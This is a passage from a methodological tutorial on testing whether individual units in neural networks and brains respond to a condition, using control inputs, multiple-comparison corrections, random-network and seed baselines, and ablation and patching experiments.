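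Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues used both kinds of control in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find out where the seizures started. One neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including several of her dressed as Catwoman, a film role she had recently played. The neuron might have been responding to the costume, but it did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. It responded to a drawing of Berry but not to other drawings. It also responded to her written name, which has none of the visual features of a face, so the neuron can't have needed those features. The Catwoman control is slightly weaker evidence than the others, because the paper reports it only as "data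 not shown".

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in whether the condition holds and in as little else as possible. For unit 4 in ARC's network, which detects new highs, one minimal pair is the sequences [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.2]. Both end on 0.2, which is a new high after 0.1 but not after 0.3. The unit's activation is 0.1 on the first sequence and 0 on the second.

But changing the 0.1 to 0.3 also turned a rise into a fall, so the unit might respond to any number higher than the one just before it. The sequences [0.15, 0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.1, 0.2] both end with a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, but 0.2 is a new high only in the first. The unit's activation is 0.05 on the first and 0 on the second, so a rise alone isn't enough to activate it.

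If a neuron responds differently to the two inputs in a minimal pair, nothing the inputs have in common can explain the difference. This rules out even shared properties the researcher never thought of, which a list of named confounds can't do. Anything that changes along with the condition remains a possible explanation, and the usual remedy is to build another pair that keeps it fixed.

The result also depends on the background that the two members of a pair share. In the three-unit network, switching A on while leaving B and C alone never changes $h_1$. It raises $h_2$ by 1 if C is absent and by 2 if C is present. It raises $h_3$ by 1 if B is present and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the researcher makes pairs by editing inputs from the original data, most inputs that have A will also have B. Removing A from those inputs always lowers $h_3$ from 1 to 0, so $h_3$ looks like a perfect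 detector of A. Minimal pairs therefore need varied backgrounds, including some without the suspected confound.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every combination of condition and confound occurs equally often, so neither predicts the other. Crossing A with B gives four kinds of input. These are the units' average activations for each kind, with C present half the time:

| | Neither | B only | A only | Both |
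|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four columns show that neither A nor B affects $h_3$ without the other. Average effects alone would not show this, because A and B each raise $h_3$ by 0.5 on average, which could also happen if the unit responded moderately to each.

$h_2$ responds to A specifically, but it isn't invariant to C. In this table, its average activation is the same with and without B, and much higher with A. The table doesn't show the effect of C because the design balances C and each average combines inputs with and without it. A plot of the individual activations would suggest that something besides A matters, because half of the inputs with A would be at 1 and half at 3.

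The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no property, and some combinations may be impossible. After the first number in a sequence, a new high is always a rise from the previous number, so only three of the four combinations of "new high" and "rise" exist. The missing combination doesn't matter here, because a unit that responded only when a number was both a new high and a rise would behave exactly like a unit that responded to every new high.

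If the original data contain enough exceptions, the researcher can get much of the same information without making new inputs. Suppose the original data set has 1,000 inputs, half of them with A. About 25 have A without B, and about 25 have B without A. The researcher can calculate the AUC for A separately for inputs with B and inputs without B. It is 0.5 in both groups for $h_1$ and 0.875 in both for $h_2$. For $h_3$ it is 1 among inputs with B and 0.5 among inputs without B. The overall score did not show this because it depends mostly on the other 950 inputs. In a real network, 25 exceptions may be too few for a reliable estimate.

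### Inputs from another distribution

Sometimes the researcher can't name the confound, or can't change it without changing the condition. The alternative is to test the unit on data from a different source, in the hope that the properties that went together in the original data don't go together there. If B agrees with A in a share $q$ of inputs, the scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC}(h_1) = q, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}(h_2) = 0.875, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}(h_3) = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

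The first data set had $q = 0.95$. In a data set where B agrees with A half the time ($q = 0.5$), the scores are the same as for the complete list of eight inputs. In one where B is usually the opposite of A ($q = 0.05$), the score of $h_1$ falls to 0.05 and that of $h_3$ to 0.525. The formulas also show that a weaker confound than the one in the first data set can spoil the ranking, since $h_3$ scores higher than $h_2$ whenever $q$ is above 0.75.

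A drop in the score on new data shows that something in the original data was raising the unit's score, but not what it was. A stable score is harder to interpret, because the new data may contain the same association or leave another one untested. Unit $h_2$ has an AUC of 0.875 for every value of $q$, but only because C has so far been unrelated to A. In data where C is the opposite of A 95% of the time, the unit's AUC would fall to 0.55.

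The researcher should also use the old data's firing threshold on the new data. When C is always absent, $h_2$ outputs 1 with A and 0 without it, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases perfectly. When C is always present, $h_2$ outputs 3 with A and 1 without it. The AUC is still 1, but at the old threshold the unit fires on every input.

### Running every input

Even when the researcher can run every possible input, as with these eight, a unit has no single correct score. Unit $h_3$ has an AUC of 0.75 if all eight inputs count equally and 0.975 if each counts as often as it occurs in the first data set. The higher figure measures how well the unit predicts A in that data, and the drop to 0.75 shows that the prediction depended on B.

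Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, chose a simple pattern task so that they could test their networks on every pattern. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 patterns of 500 bits each into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as selective only if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for any other pattern. In 220 networks trained under their standard conditions, an average of about 18 hidden units per network met this requirement.

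The test covered all 500 of those patterns, but about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ patterns of 500 bits are possible, so confounds could remain. All members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, while patterns from other classes had a random mix of ones and zeros there. A unit could therefore separate the class perfectly by responding either to the whole block or to a well-chosen part of it. Gale and colleagues accept that "all inputs" usually means all the data one can reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and they leave experimenters and reviewers to decide what is reasonable.

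### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known example of the untested-input problem comes from the same recordings as the Halle Berry neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects, and noted which ones activated a neuron. In a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had activated a neuron, mixed with other pictures. One patient saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. A neuron in this patient's hippocampus responded to all seven and was nearly silent for most of the other 80. Its AUC for separating the two groups was 1.00.

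The seven photographs were deliberately different from one another, so the neuron was probably not responding to a particular pose or dress. Its silence for the other 80 pictures is weaker evidence that it responds to only one concept. If a neuron stays silent for $n$ stimuli drawn at random from a pool, then with 95% confidence it responds to less than about $3/n$ of that pool. For 80 pictures the limit is 3.7%. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), written by some of the same researchers, estimates that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. So even if the 80 pictures had shown different concepts, chosen at random, the neuron could still respond to about 370 others. Lowering the limit to a single concept would take around 30,000 pictures. The patients saw each picture six times for one second, so showing 30,000 would take 50 hours,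 but a session lasted about 30 minutes.

The next day the researchers showed the patient many more pictures related to Aniston. They report in Scientific American that the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. From the first day's pictures, they could not have told whether the neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston or to blonde actresses in *Friends*. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who are Jedi in the *Star Wars* films. Researchers can always widen the description to fit a new result, but the wider description needs its own controls, such as other members of the cast and other blonde actresses.

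Even on the day of the 87 pictures, the neuron did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted those photographs among the pictures that lacked the condition when they calculated the AUC. The perfect score is therefore for "Jennifer Aniston alone", and it would have been lower for "Jennifer Aniston is in the picture".

The 2005 paper states that the recordings covered only "a tiny portion of stimulus space" and does not claim that any neuron codes for just one thing. It argues that a neuron found this way probably responds to other subjects too. If it responded to only one subject out of everything the patient knew, the researchers would have been very lucky to include that subject among a hundred or so pictures. Gale and colleagues cite an estimate that 50 to 150 other images would activate the Aniston neuron. *Encoding of long-term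 associations through neural unitization in the human medial temporal lobe* later reported neurons that responded to several stimuli, most of them associated with one another. Most of these neurons responded in the same way to each of their stimuli, so their activity alone couldn't show which one the patient was looking at.

### A neuron that was silent in the food zone

In a simulated world, the experimenter can change the environment and see whether the unit's activity changes with it. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin did this in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (*Neural Computation*, 2001), using simulated animals that had to find food and avoid poison. The same activity pattern turned out to have two different explanations.

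The animals, or agents, lived in a walled square arena of 30 by 30 cells. It held 250 items of poison, scattered throughout, and 30 items of food in a zone of 10 by 10 cells in the south-west corner. An agent lived for 150 steps, and its score was the number of food items it ate minus the number of poison items, divided by 30. It could sense whether its own cell and three cells ahead contained an item or a wall, but it could tell food from poison only when standing on the item. Some agents also had a position sensor, which gave their coordinates. In some versions of the arena, agents could also sense the border of the food zone.

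A network of 15 to 50 neurons controlled each agent. Apart from the sensory neurons, each neuron output either 1 or 0 and could receive signals from all the others. Simulated evolution set the weights over 10,000 to 30,000 generations. In each generation, the computer tested 100 agents and selected pairs of them, with high scorers more likely to be selected. It then combined each pair's weights and made small random changes.

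Successful agents switched between exploring, in which they walked in straight lines past items at their sides, and grazing, in which they turned to inspect those items and stayed within a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues mapped each neuron's average activity over the cells of the arena and found one that was usually active outside the food zone and silent inside it. They called it a command neuron, a term from biology for a neuron that triggers a pattern of behaviour.

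The map suggests that the neuron tracks being outside the food zone. But the food zone was always in the same corner during evolution, so position was a confound. Agents also eat more often inside the zone, so the time since the last meal was another. Moving the zone to the middle of the northern wall separates some of these explanations:

| What the neuron tracks | In the old zone, now without food | In the new zone |
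|---|---|---|
| Being outside the food zone | Active | Silent |
| Position in the arena | Silent | Active |
| Time since the last meal | Active | Silent after a meal |

In agents with a position sensor, the map did not change. The neuron stayed silent in the south-west corner, although there was no longer a food zone there. These agents grazed in the wrong place, and their scores fell to nearly zero. Their neuron tracked position, but its activity also depended on which way the agent was facing. When an agent faced north or east, out of the zone, the silent area extended further in that direction. An agent that had just walked out by accident therefore kept grazing for a while and was more likely to turn back.

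In agents without a position sensor, the silent area moved to the northern wall along with the food, and the agents coped well. This rules out position, but as the table shows, it doesn't distinguish between being in the zone and having eaten recently. Placing a single item of food far outside the zone would separate the two directly. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues instead looked at the timing of the activity. They found that the neuron fell silent immediately after a meal, then became steadily more likely to fire again with each step without food. Because of the network's wiring, eating strongly inhibits the neuron. Fluctuating signals from the rest of the network eventually push it over its threshold, and a connection from the neuron to itself then keeps it active until the next meal.

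The researchers also tested the agents, which had evolved with one food zone, in an arena with two. In agents without a position sensor, the neuron was silent in both zones. These agents grazed in one zone until food became scarce, then explored, found the other and grazed there. Agents with a position sensor grazed only in the south-west corner.

Changing the amount of poison showed that the neuron tracks "time since the last meal" only under certain conditions. With 450 items of poison instead of 250, the probability of firing still rose with time since eating, though at a different rate. With fewer than 250, the relation became distorted, and eventually the probability no longer rose steadily, so the neuron's activity was a poor guide to the time since eating. With no poison, the agents' performance fell by 10%. Poison contributes to the fluctuations in the neuron's input, and evolution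 had adjusted the weights to the usual amount. Tests in the original arena alone would not have revealed this dependence on poison.

The neuron's activity also reflects walls as well as time, much as $h_2$ reflects C as well as A. In the best agent without a position sensor, a silent neuron had a 51% chance of firing again at any step where the agent sensed a wall and an 8% chance elsewhere. To find out how much this description left out, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the neuron in an evolved agent with a random process that had only those two probabilities. With the best choice of probabilities, the agent scored 0.39, while the best agent with its own neuron scored 0.42. The description therefore captures most, but not quite all, of what the neuron contributes to the score.

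They also clamped the neuron, with these results for one agent of each type:

| Agent and state of the neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Position sensor, held active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| Position sensor, held silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
| No position sensor, normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
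| No position sensor, held active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| No position sensor, held silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

Holding the neuron active made both agents explore. They found the zone as quickly as usual but took about four times as long to return after leaving it. Holding it silent made both agents graze, and they took about twice as long to find the zone in the first place. The neuron clearly controls the switch between exploring and grazing. But clamping it has much the same effect in both agents, so only the changes to the arena revealed that one agent's neuron tracks position and the other's mainly tracks time since eating.

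Not every agent had such a neuron. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in a preprint of the same paper, mention agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the arena, away from the walls. These agents searched by walking in diagonals and also seemed to switch between kinds of behaviour, but no single neuron was responsible for the switch. The preprint suggests that several command neurons may share control, but it gives no measurements, and the journal version omits the passage.

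## Checking that the search itself did not produce the result

Control inputs help when a unit responds to a confound instead of the condition. But the top unit may respond to neither, and may have scored highest only by chance, because the researcher scored so many units. Similarly, if 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get ten heads.

### The best of many unrelated units

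Suppose that no unit in a network has anything to do with the condition, and a researcher scores each one by its correlation with the label on 50 inputs. The true correlation is zero, but a sample of 50 inputs will give a value somewhat above or below it. These values roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ inputs, which is 0.14 here. The researcher reports only the highest one. If $M_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

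$$\text{expected best correlation} \approx \frac{M_n}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$M_n$ is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Dividing by $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.07, gives 0.22 for the best of 10 units and 0.46 for the best of 1,000. Other cases work the same way:

| Units searched | 50 inputs | 500 inputs | 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
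| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The normal distribution is an approximation. With normally distributed activations, the exact average for 1,000 units and 50 inputs is about 0.44. If the researcher also accepts strong negative correlations, the best of 1,000 rises to about 0.49.

The approximation fails badly for units that rarely fire. Suppose only one of the 50 inputs has the condition, and each of 1,000 units fires on one input chosen at random. About 20 units will fire on the input with the condition and get a correlation of 1.

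The calculation also assumes that the units are independent of one another and that the inputs are too. Units in a real network are often similar, which lowers the expected best score because the search covers fewer different units. Dependence between inputs raises the expected best score. Neighbouring characters in a text are usually either all inside a quotation or all outside it, and a unit's activation may also change slowly. In that case, 5,000 consecutive characters may provide no more evidence than a few dozen independent inputs.

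### Scoring the chosen unit on new inputs

The simplest remedy is to choose the unit on one set of inputs and score it on another. The researcher divides the inputs before looking at any activations, then uses the first set to choose the unit, the sign of its response, the firing threshold and the way of summarizing its activations. The researcher scores the unit on the second set without changing any of these choices. If the unit has no relation to the condition, its second score will be zero on average, however many units the search covered.

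Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the same separation for neuron explanations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason for it by treating the search for a neuron's description as learning in reverse. A description tends to fit the inputs that suggested it better than new ones, just as a trained network tends to do better on its training examples.

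The two sets should come from different passages, because neighbouring characters are too similar to count as new inputs. The researcher must also not choose another unit if the second score is poor, since the second set would then be part of the search.

Selection also inflates the measured size of real effects. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched the 1,024 attention heads (separate attention components) of Mistral-7B, a language model, for any that represent demographic groups similarly when the groups give similar survey answers. Each head's score was the correlation between the similarity of the groups' representations and the similarity of their answers. For groups based on age and political party, the best head scored 0.74. When Robbani chose heads on part of the data and scored them on the rest, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups based on race and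 religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

Repeating the split also shows how stable the choice of head is. The same head came first in 87 of 200 random splits of the groups based on religion and party. Robbani calls the choice of head for race and religion a lottery, so a claim about any one head would be hard to defend in that case.

### Shuffling the labels and counting the attempts

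Splitting the inputs is expensive when few of them have the condition. Shuffling the labels makes use of all of them:

1. Keep the recorded activations, but reassign the labels to the inputs at random. This removes any relation between the two, apart from chance.
2. Repeat the whole search, including the choice of threshold, and write down the best score.
3. Do this $B$ times.
4. Count the shuffles whose best score was at least as high as the real one, and calculate

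$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{B + 1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula. The smallest possible value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. For a small network, 999 shuffles take little compute because the activations stay the same.

The second step has to cover every unit, because the researcher needs to know how well the best of 1,000 units does by chance. Shuffling the labels and rescoring only the winning unit would show this for just one unit. For consecutive text, the researcher should also move the labels of whole passages together, to preserve the similarity between neighbours. Robbani shuffled the groups and found that, in 5% of shuffles, the best of the 1,024 heads exceeded a correlation threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six types of group. For every type, the best score with the real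 groups was above that threshold.

The researcher can also correct for the number of units by calculation. At the usual 5% level, a search through 1,000 unrelated units will produce about 50 "significant" ones. In a larger example from *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), testing all 6,320 possible directed connections among 80 neurons would produce about 316 false discoveries. The Dead Salmons paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of places tested, the analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond.

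The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 inputs, a single unit needs a correlation of about 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level, but the best of 1,000 units needs 0.52. If the units are independent, shuffling gives nearly the same threshold. If the 1,000 units are 100 groups of ten identical copies, the threshold from shuffling drops to about 0.45, while the Bonferroni threshold stays at 0.52.

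The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false discovery, which suits a claim about a single neuron. For a list of candidates, the researcher may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that this procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries on the list and is much less strict than Bonferroni.

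The number of attempts includes every condition the researcher tried. Knauer and Rodner searched 2,304 neurons for responses to medical diagnosis categories in four prediction tasks, and corrected for every neuron-category pair. They then tested the best pair from each task. Two were significant, and the other two had $p$-values of 0.89 and 1.00. The neuron with the $p$-value of 1.00 was more strongly associated with transport accidents than any other neuron in the network, but some neuron always ranks first, so ranking first is not evidence by itself. The correction assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across categories, which Knauer and Rodner list as a limitation.

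### Untrained networks

A unit can pass all of these tests even if nobody has trained the network. Suppose a hidden unit receives ten independent random numbers, like those in ARC's tests, through ten random weights. Its total, before the ReLU, has this correlation with the first number:

$$r = \frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{10}^2}}$$

In a layer of 1,000 such units, the best one typically has a correlation above 0.8, because its first weight happens to be large compared with the others. This correlation is real, so it holds on new inputs and is much higher than the correlations found with shuffled labels.

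To find out how high a score the search can produce without training, the researcher builds many networks with the same architecture but random weights, repeats the whole search in each, and compares their best scores with the trained network's. The formula for $p$ still applies, with untrained networks in place of shuffles.

Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) showed in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* that selective units can be common without training. They simulated 14 recurrent networks, each with 500 randomly connected units. The networks received irregular pulses at an average rate of 8 or 16 per second, scaled so that a network's average activity was the same for both rates. A unit counted as selective if its AUC for telling the rates apart fell outside the range containing 95% of the values from shuffled labels. About 5% of units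 would pass this test by chance, but on average 36% of excitatory units, which raise the activity of the units they connect to, and 35% of inhibitory units, which lower it, passed. The share ranged from 14% to 82% across the 14 networks, so a single random network is a poor baseline.

Most of this selectivity was weak. The AUC was on average only 0.04 away from 0.5, which is about enough to be significant with 400 trials at each rate. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates to 10 and 20 pulses per second, an average of 22% of units gained or lost selectivity. The study was a response to recordings from rodents doing a similar task, in which the AUC was on average between 0.05 and 0.08 away from 0.5. Random wiring produces selectivity nearly as strong, so selectivity of this strength doesn't show that learning or development connected the neurons for the task.

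Recent work on language models has produced similar results with trained classifiers. The Dead Salmons paper compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. For each layer, a linear classifier was trained to predict from the activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The classifiers for every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those for the random copies. A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activation, so a classifier can learn which words go with positive reviews. When the classifiers were trained to predict parts of speech, those for the middle layers of the trained network did do better than those for the random copies.

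*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model described what each unit responds to, then used the description to pick out the words that activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for random transformers as for trained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) found only a slight advantage for the trained model. However, Heap and colleagues found that units in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

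This control therefore matters most for simple conditions. A unit that responds to quotation marks could easily arise from random weights, because the mark is part of the current input. A unit that responds throughout a quotation is less likely to arise this way because it needs memory, but even a random recurrent network retains some trace of past inputs, as the pulse experiment shows.

The result depends on how the network is randomised. Heap and colleagues found that drawing new weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than using the model's weights from before training. The Dead Salmons paper describes randomising only part of a language model, in a test of whether its activations reveal where places are. The test keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomises the layers after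 them. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This drops to about 38% after the random layers, and is slightly higher than that after the trained layers. Most of what a classifier finds in the later layers was therefore already in the embeddings.

If the best units in untrained networks score as high as the candidate, the score is not evidence that training produced the response. The trained network may still use the unit, since training can build on responses that random weights produce by chance. If the candidate scores much higher, training probably strengthened the response, but the unit may still respond to a confound useful for the task.

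### Arbitrary labels for words

A classifier can also succeed by memorising individual words, which is how the classifier in the film-review test could do well on random activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a classifier can memorise. They gave every distinct word a random label from the 45 parts of speech in their data and used that label wherever the word appeared. They then trained the same classifier on the real labels and on the arbitrary ones, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model:

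| Classifier | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise random labels nearly as well as it can identify parts of speech. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a classifier's accuracy on real labels and on random ones "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

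The arbitrary task is an imperfect baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that its best solution is a lookup table, unlike in real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on arbitrary labels dropped substantially when the classifier received activations from a random model. The score therefore depends on both the classifier and how easily words can be recognised from the activations. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

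A single unit can't memorise thousands of words, but it may score well in the search by responding to a few frequent ones. To check for this, the researcher can give each distinct word a random label, keeping the share of positive labels about the same, and repeat the search. Ordinary shuffling would underestimate how well a unit can do by recognising words, because it can give different labels to different occurrences of the same word.

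### Training again from other seeds

A network's starting weights are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training again with another seed shows whether a finding depends on them.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most. This is another best-of-many search, with 98,304 candidates in each version, so they repeated it with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the best correlation the mixtures produced.

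Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an average correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline. The figure was 4.16% for GPT2-small and 1.26% for Pythia-160M, another small language model. The neurons that recurred usually had a clear interpretation. For example, one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues acknowledge. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a similar method on five versions of GPT-2 small and found that 11.33% of neurons recurred at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. A large majority of neurons have no close counterpart at any of these cut-offs.

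If a neuron doesn't recur in other networks, the claim about the original network can still be true. Another network may divide the same information among several units or work without it, as some of the simulated animals switched between exploring and grazing without a command neuron. If the neuron does recur, it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights, but it may still respond to a confound, because all the networks learned from the same data.

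Small networks take little compute to retrain, so a researcher can train 20, repeat the search in each, and report how many contain a neuron that passes the test on new inputs. The report should include the networks where the search failed. If each network has 50 neurons and the researcher shows only the clearest one from all 20 networks, that neuron was selected from 1,000 candidates.

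## Silencing, clamping and activating the unit

A unit that has passed the tests so far responds to the condition, but it may still have no effect on the network's output. To check, the researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the unit's activation with another number and lets the rest of the calculation continue. Nothing else is altered, so any difference in the output must come from the new number. In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to choose which time steps to overwrite. Overwriting a single step shows the effect of the activation at that step, whereas overwriting every step also removes anything the unit would have carried forward.

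### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a unit's activation $a$ is 3 when the condition holds and 1 when it doesn't, and the condition holds for half of the inputs. The network has to report whether the condition holds, and it answers yes when $y = a - 2$ is positive. A later unit, $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, also receives the activation. Normally $g$ is 0 because $a$ never falls below 1, but a positive $g$ would spoil the network's answers on a second, unrelated task.

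| Intervention | $a$ with the condition | $a$ without it | Correct answers | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Resampled ablation | 3 or 1 at random | 3 or 1 at random | 50% | 0 |
| Clamping high | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Clamping low | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Patching from a matched input | 1 | 3 | 0% | 0 |

This unit never outputs zero, so zero ablation damages the second task and makes it look as if the network normally used the unit for both tasks. Setting the unit to its mean of 2 avoids that damage. However, the unit never outputs 2 either, and a later unit that responded only to values between 1.5 and 2.5 would become active for the first time.

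Morcos and colleagues compared clamping units to zero with clamping them to their mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in their experiments. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used the mean, because zeros would change the average signal that the next layer receives. A ReLU unit that is silent for most inputs outputs zero far more often than its mean, which may explain why zero did less damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. For a unit like the one in the table, the mean is closer to its normal output than zero is.

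Resampled ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is always a value the unit really outputs, but it may not fit the other units' activations, and the researcher has to average over many draws. A useful variant draws only from inputs that match the original on whether the condition is present. In the three-unit network above, $h_2$ outputs 3 or 1 when A is present, depending on C. Swapping its activations among inputs with A scrambles what it conveys about C but leaves it as informative about A as before. If the network's output changes, the network is using information from $h_2$ other than whether A is present.

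Clamping tests whether the activation moves the output in the expected direction. The clamped value should lie within the unit's usual range, for example at its averages with and without the condition. The command neuron in the simulated animals had only two possible values, so clamping could not take it outside that range. Clamping a ReLU unit at ten times its normal maximum will usually change something, but the unit never reaches that value in normal operation.

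The researcher should report results separately for inputs with and without the condition. Zero ablation makes the network in the table answer no every time. If only 10% of inputs have the condition, overall accuracy drops by only 10 percentage points, to 90%, even though the network now fails on every input with the condition.

### Copying an activation from a matched input

Activation patching uses the minimal pairs described earlier. The researcher runs the network on both members of a pair, then runs one of them again with the candidate's activation copied from the other. The share of the output difference that the copied activation reproduces is

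$$\text{share restored} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{without}}}{y_{\text{with}} - y_{\text{without}}}$$

where $y_{\text{with}}$ and $y_{\text{without}}$ are the normal outputs for the two inputs and $y_{\text{patched}}$ is the output for the input without the condition after patching.

In the network above, the share is 1 because only the unit affects $y$. Suppose that a second unit, $c$, outputs 2 with the condition and 0 without it, and that $y = a + c - 3$. The normal outputs are 2 and −2. Copying $a = 3$ into the input without the condition gives $3 + 0 - 3 = 0$, so the share is $(0+2)/(2+2)$, or one half. The other half of the difference comes from $c$.

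Patching is a narrower test than silencing. The two inputs in a minimal pair share most of their properties, so copying the unit's activation from one to the other changes only what the unit conveys about their difference, while silencing removes everything the unit conveys. The effect of patching could still be due to a confound that changes along with the condition.

### Comparisons that make the effect meaningful

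Overwriting almost any active unit may disturb the output, so the effect should be compared with that of overwriting other units. The fairest comparison is with units in the same layer that have a similar average and spread of activation, since silencing a very active unit changes more numbers by larger amounts. A researcher can compare the candidate with every other unit in a small network, but usually uses a random sample in a large one. Ghorbani and Zou removed 20 random filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, and its accuracy didn't change. (A filter is a convolutional network's version of a unit, applied at every position in the image.) Random filters may be less active than the candidates, so this is a weaker control than a matched sample.

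Zero ablation can also be tried on inputs without the condition, but if the unit already outputs zero on them, ablating it changes nothing, however the network uses it. Clamping the unit to a high value on those inputs is more informative. If the network uses the unit as a signal for the condition, it should then behave as if the condition were present.

The researcher should also test the network on tasks that don't depend on the condition, because a unit that keeps the whole network working will appear necessary for everything. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with contribution decomposition*, made this comparison in the image classifier ResNet-50. They removed the 2% of channels (filter outputs) in a layer that contributed most to recognizing black widow spiders. Accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while accuracy on other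 classes hardly changed.

Measuring accuracy on each class separately can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou et al. (2018) found that silencing any single unit left overall accuracy intact but significantly reduced accuracy on specific classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) discuss this result in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They note that the class that suffers isn't always the one the unit responds to most, and that gains on other classes often made up for the loss.

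### Necessary and sufficient units

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it can produce the behaviour while the other units stay as they are. Silencing the unit tests necessity, and activating it when the condition is absent tests sufficiency. The two tests can give different results. For example, if the network outputs yes only when two units are both active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, whereas if either active unit is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

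A stricter test of sufficiency is to keep the candidate units and silence all the others. Melander and colleagues also ran this test, and with only the selected channels left in the layer, ResNet-50 could still recognise black widows accurately, but not other classes. A single unit will rarely pass, because it needs other units to supply its input or to turn its activation into an answer.

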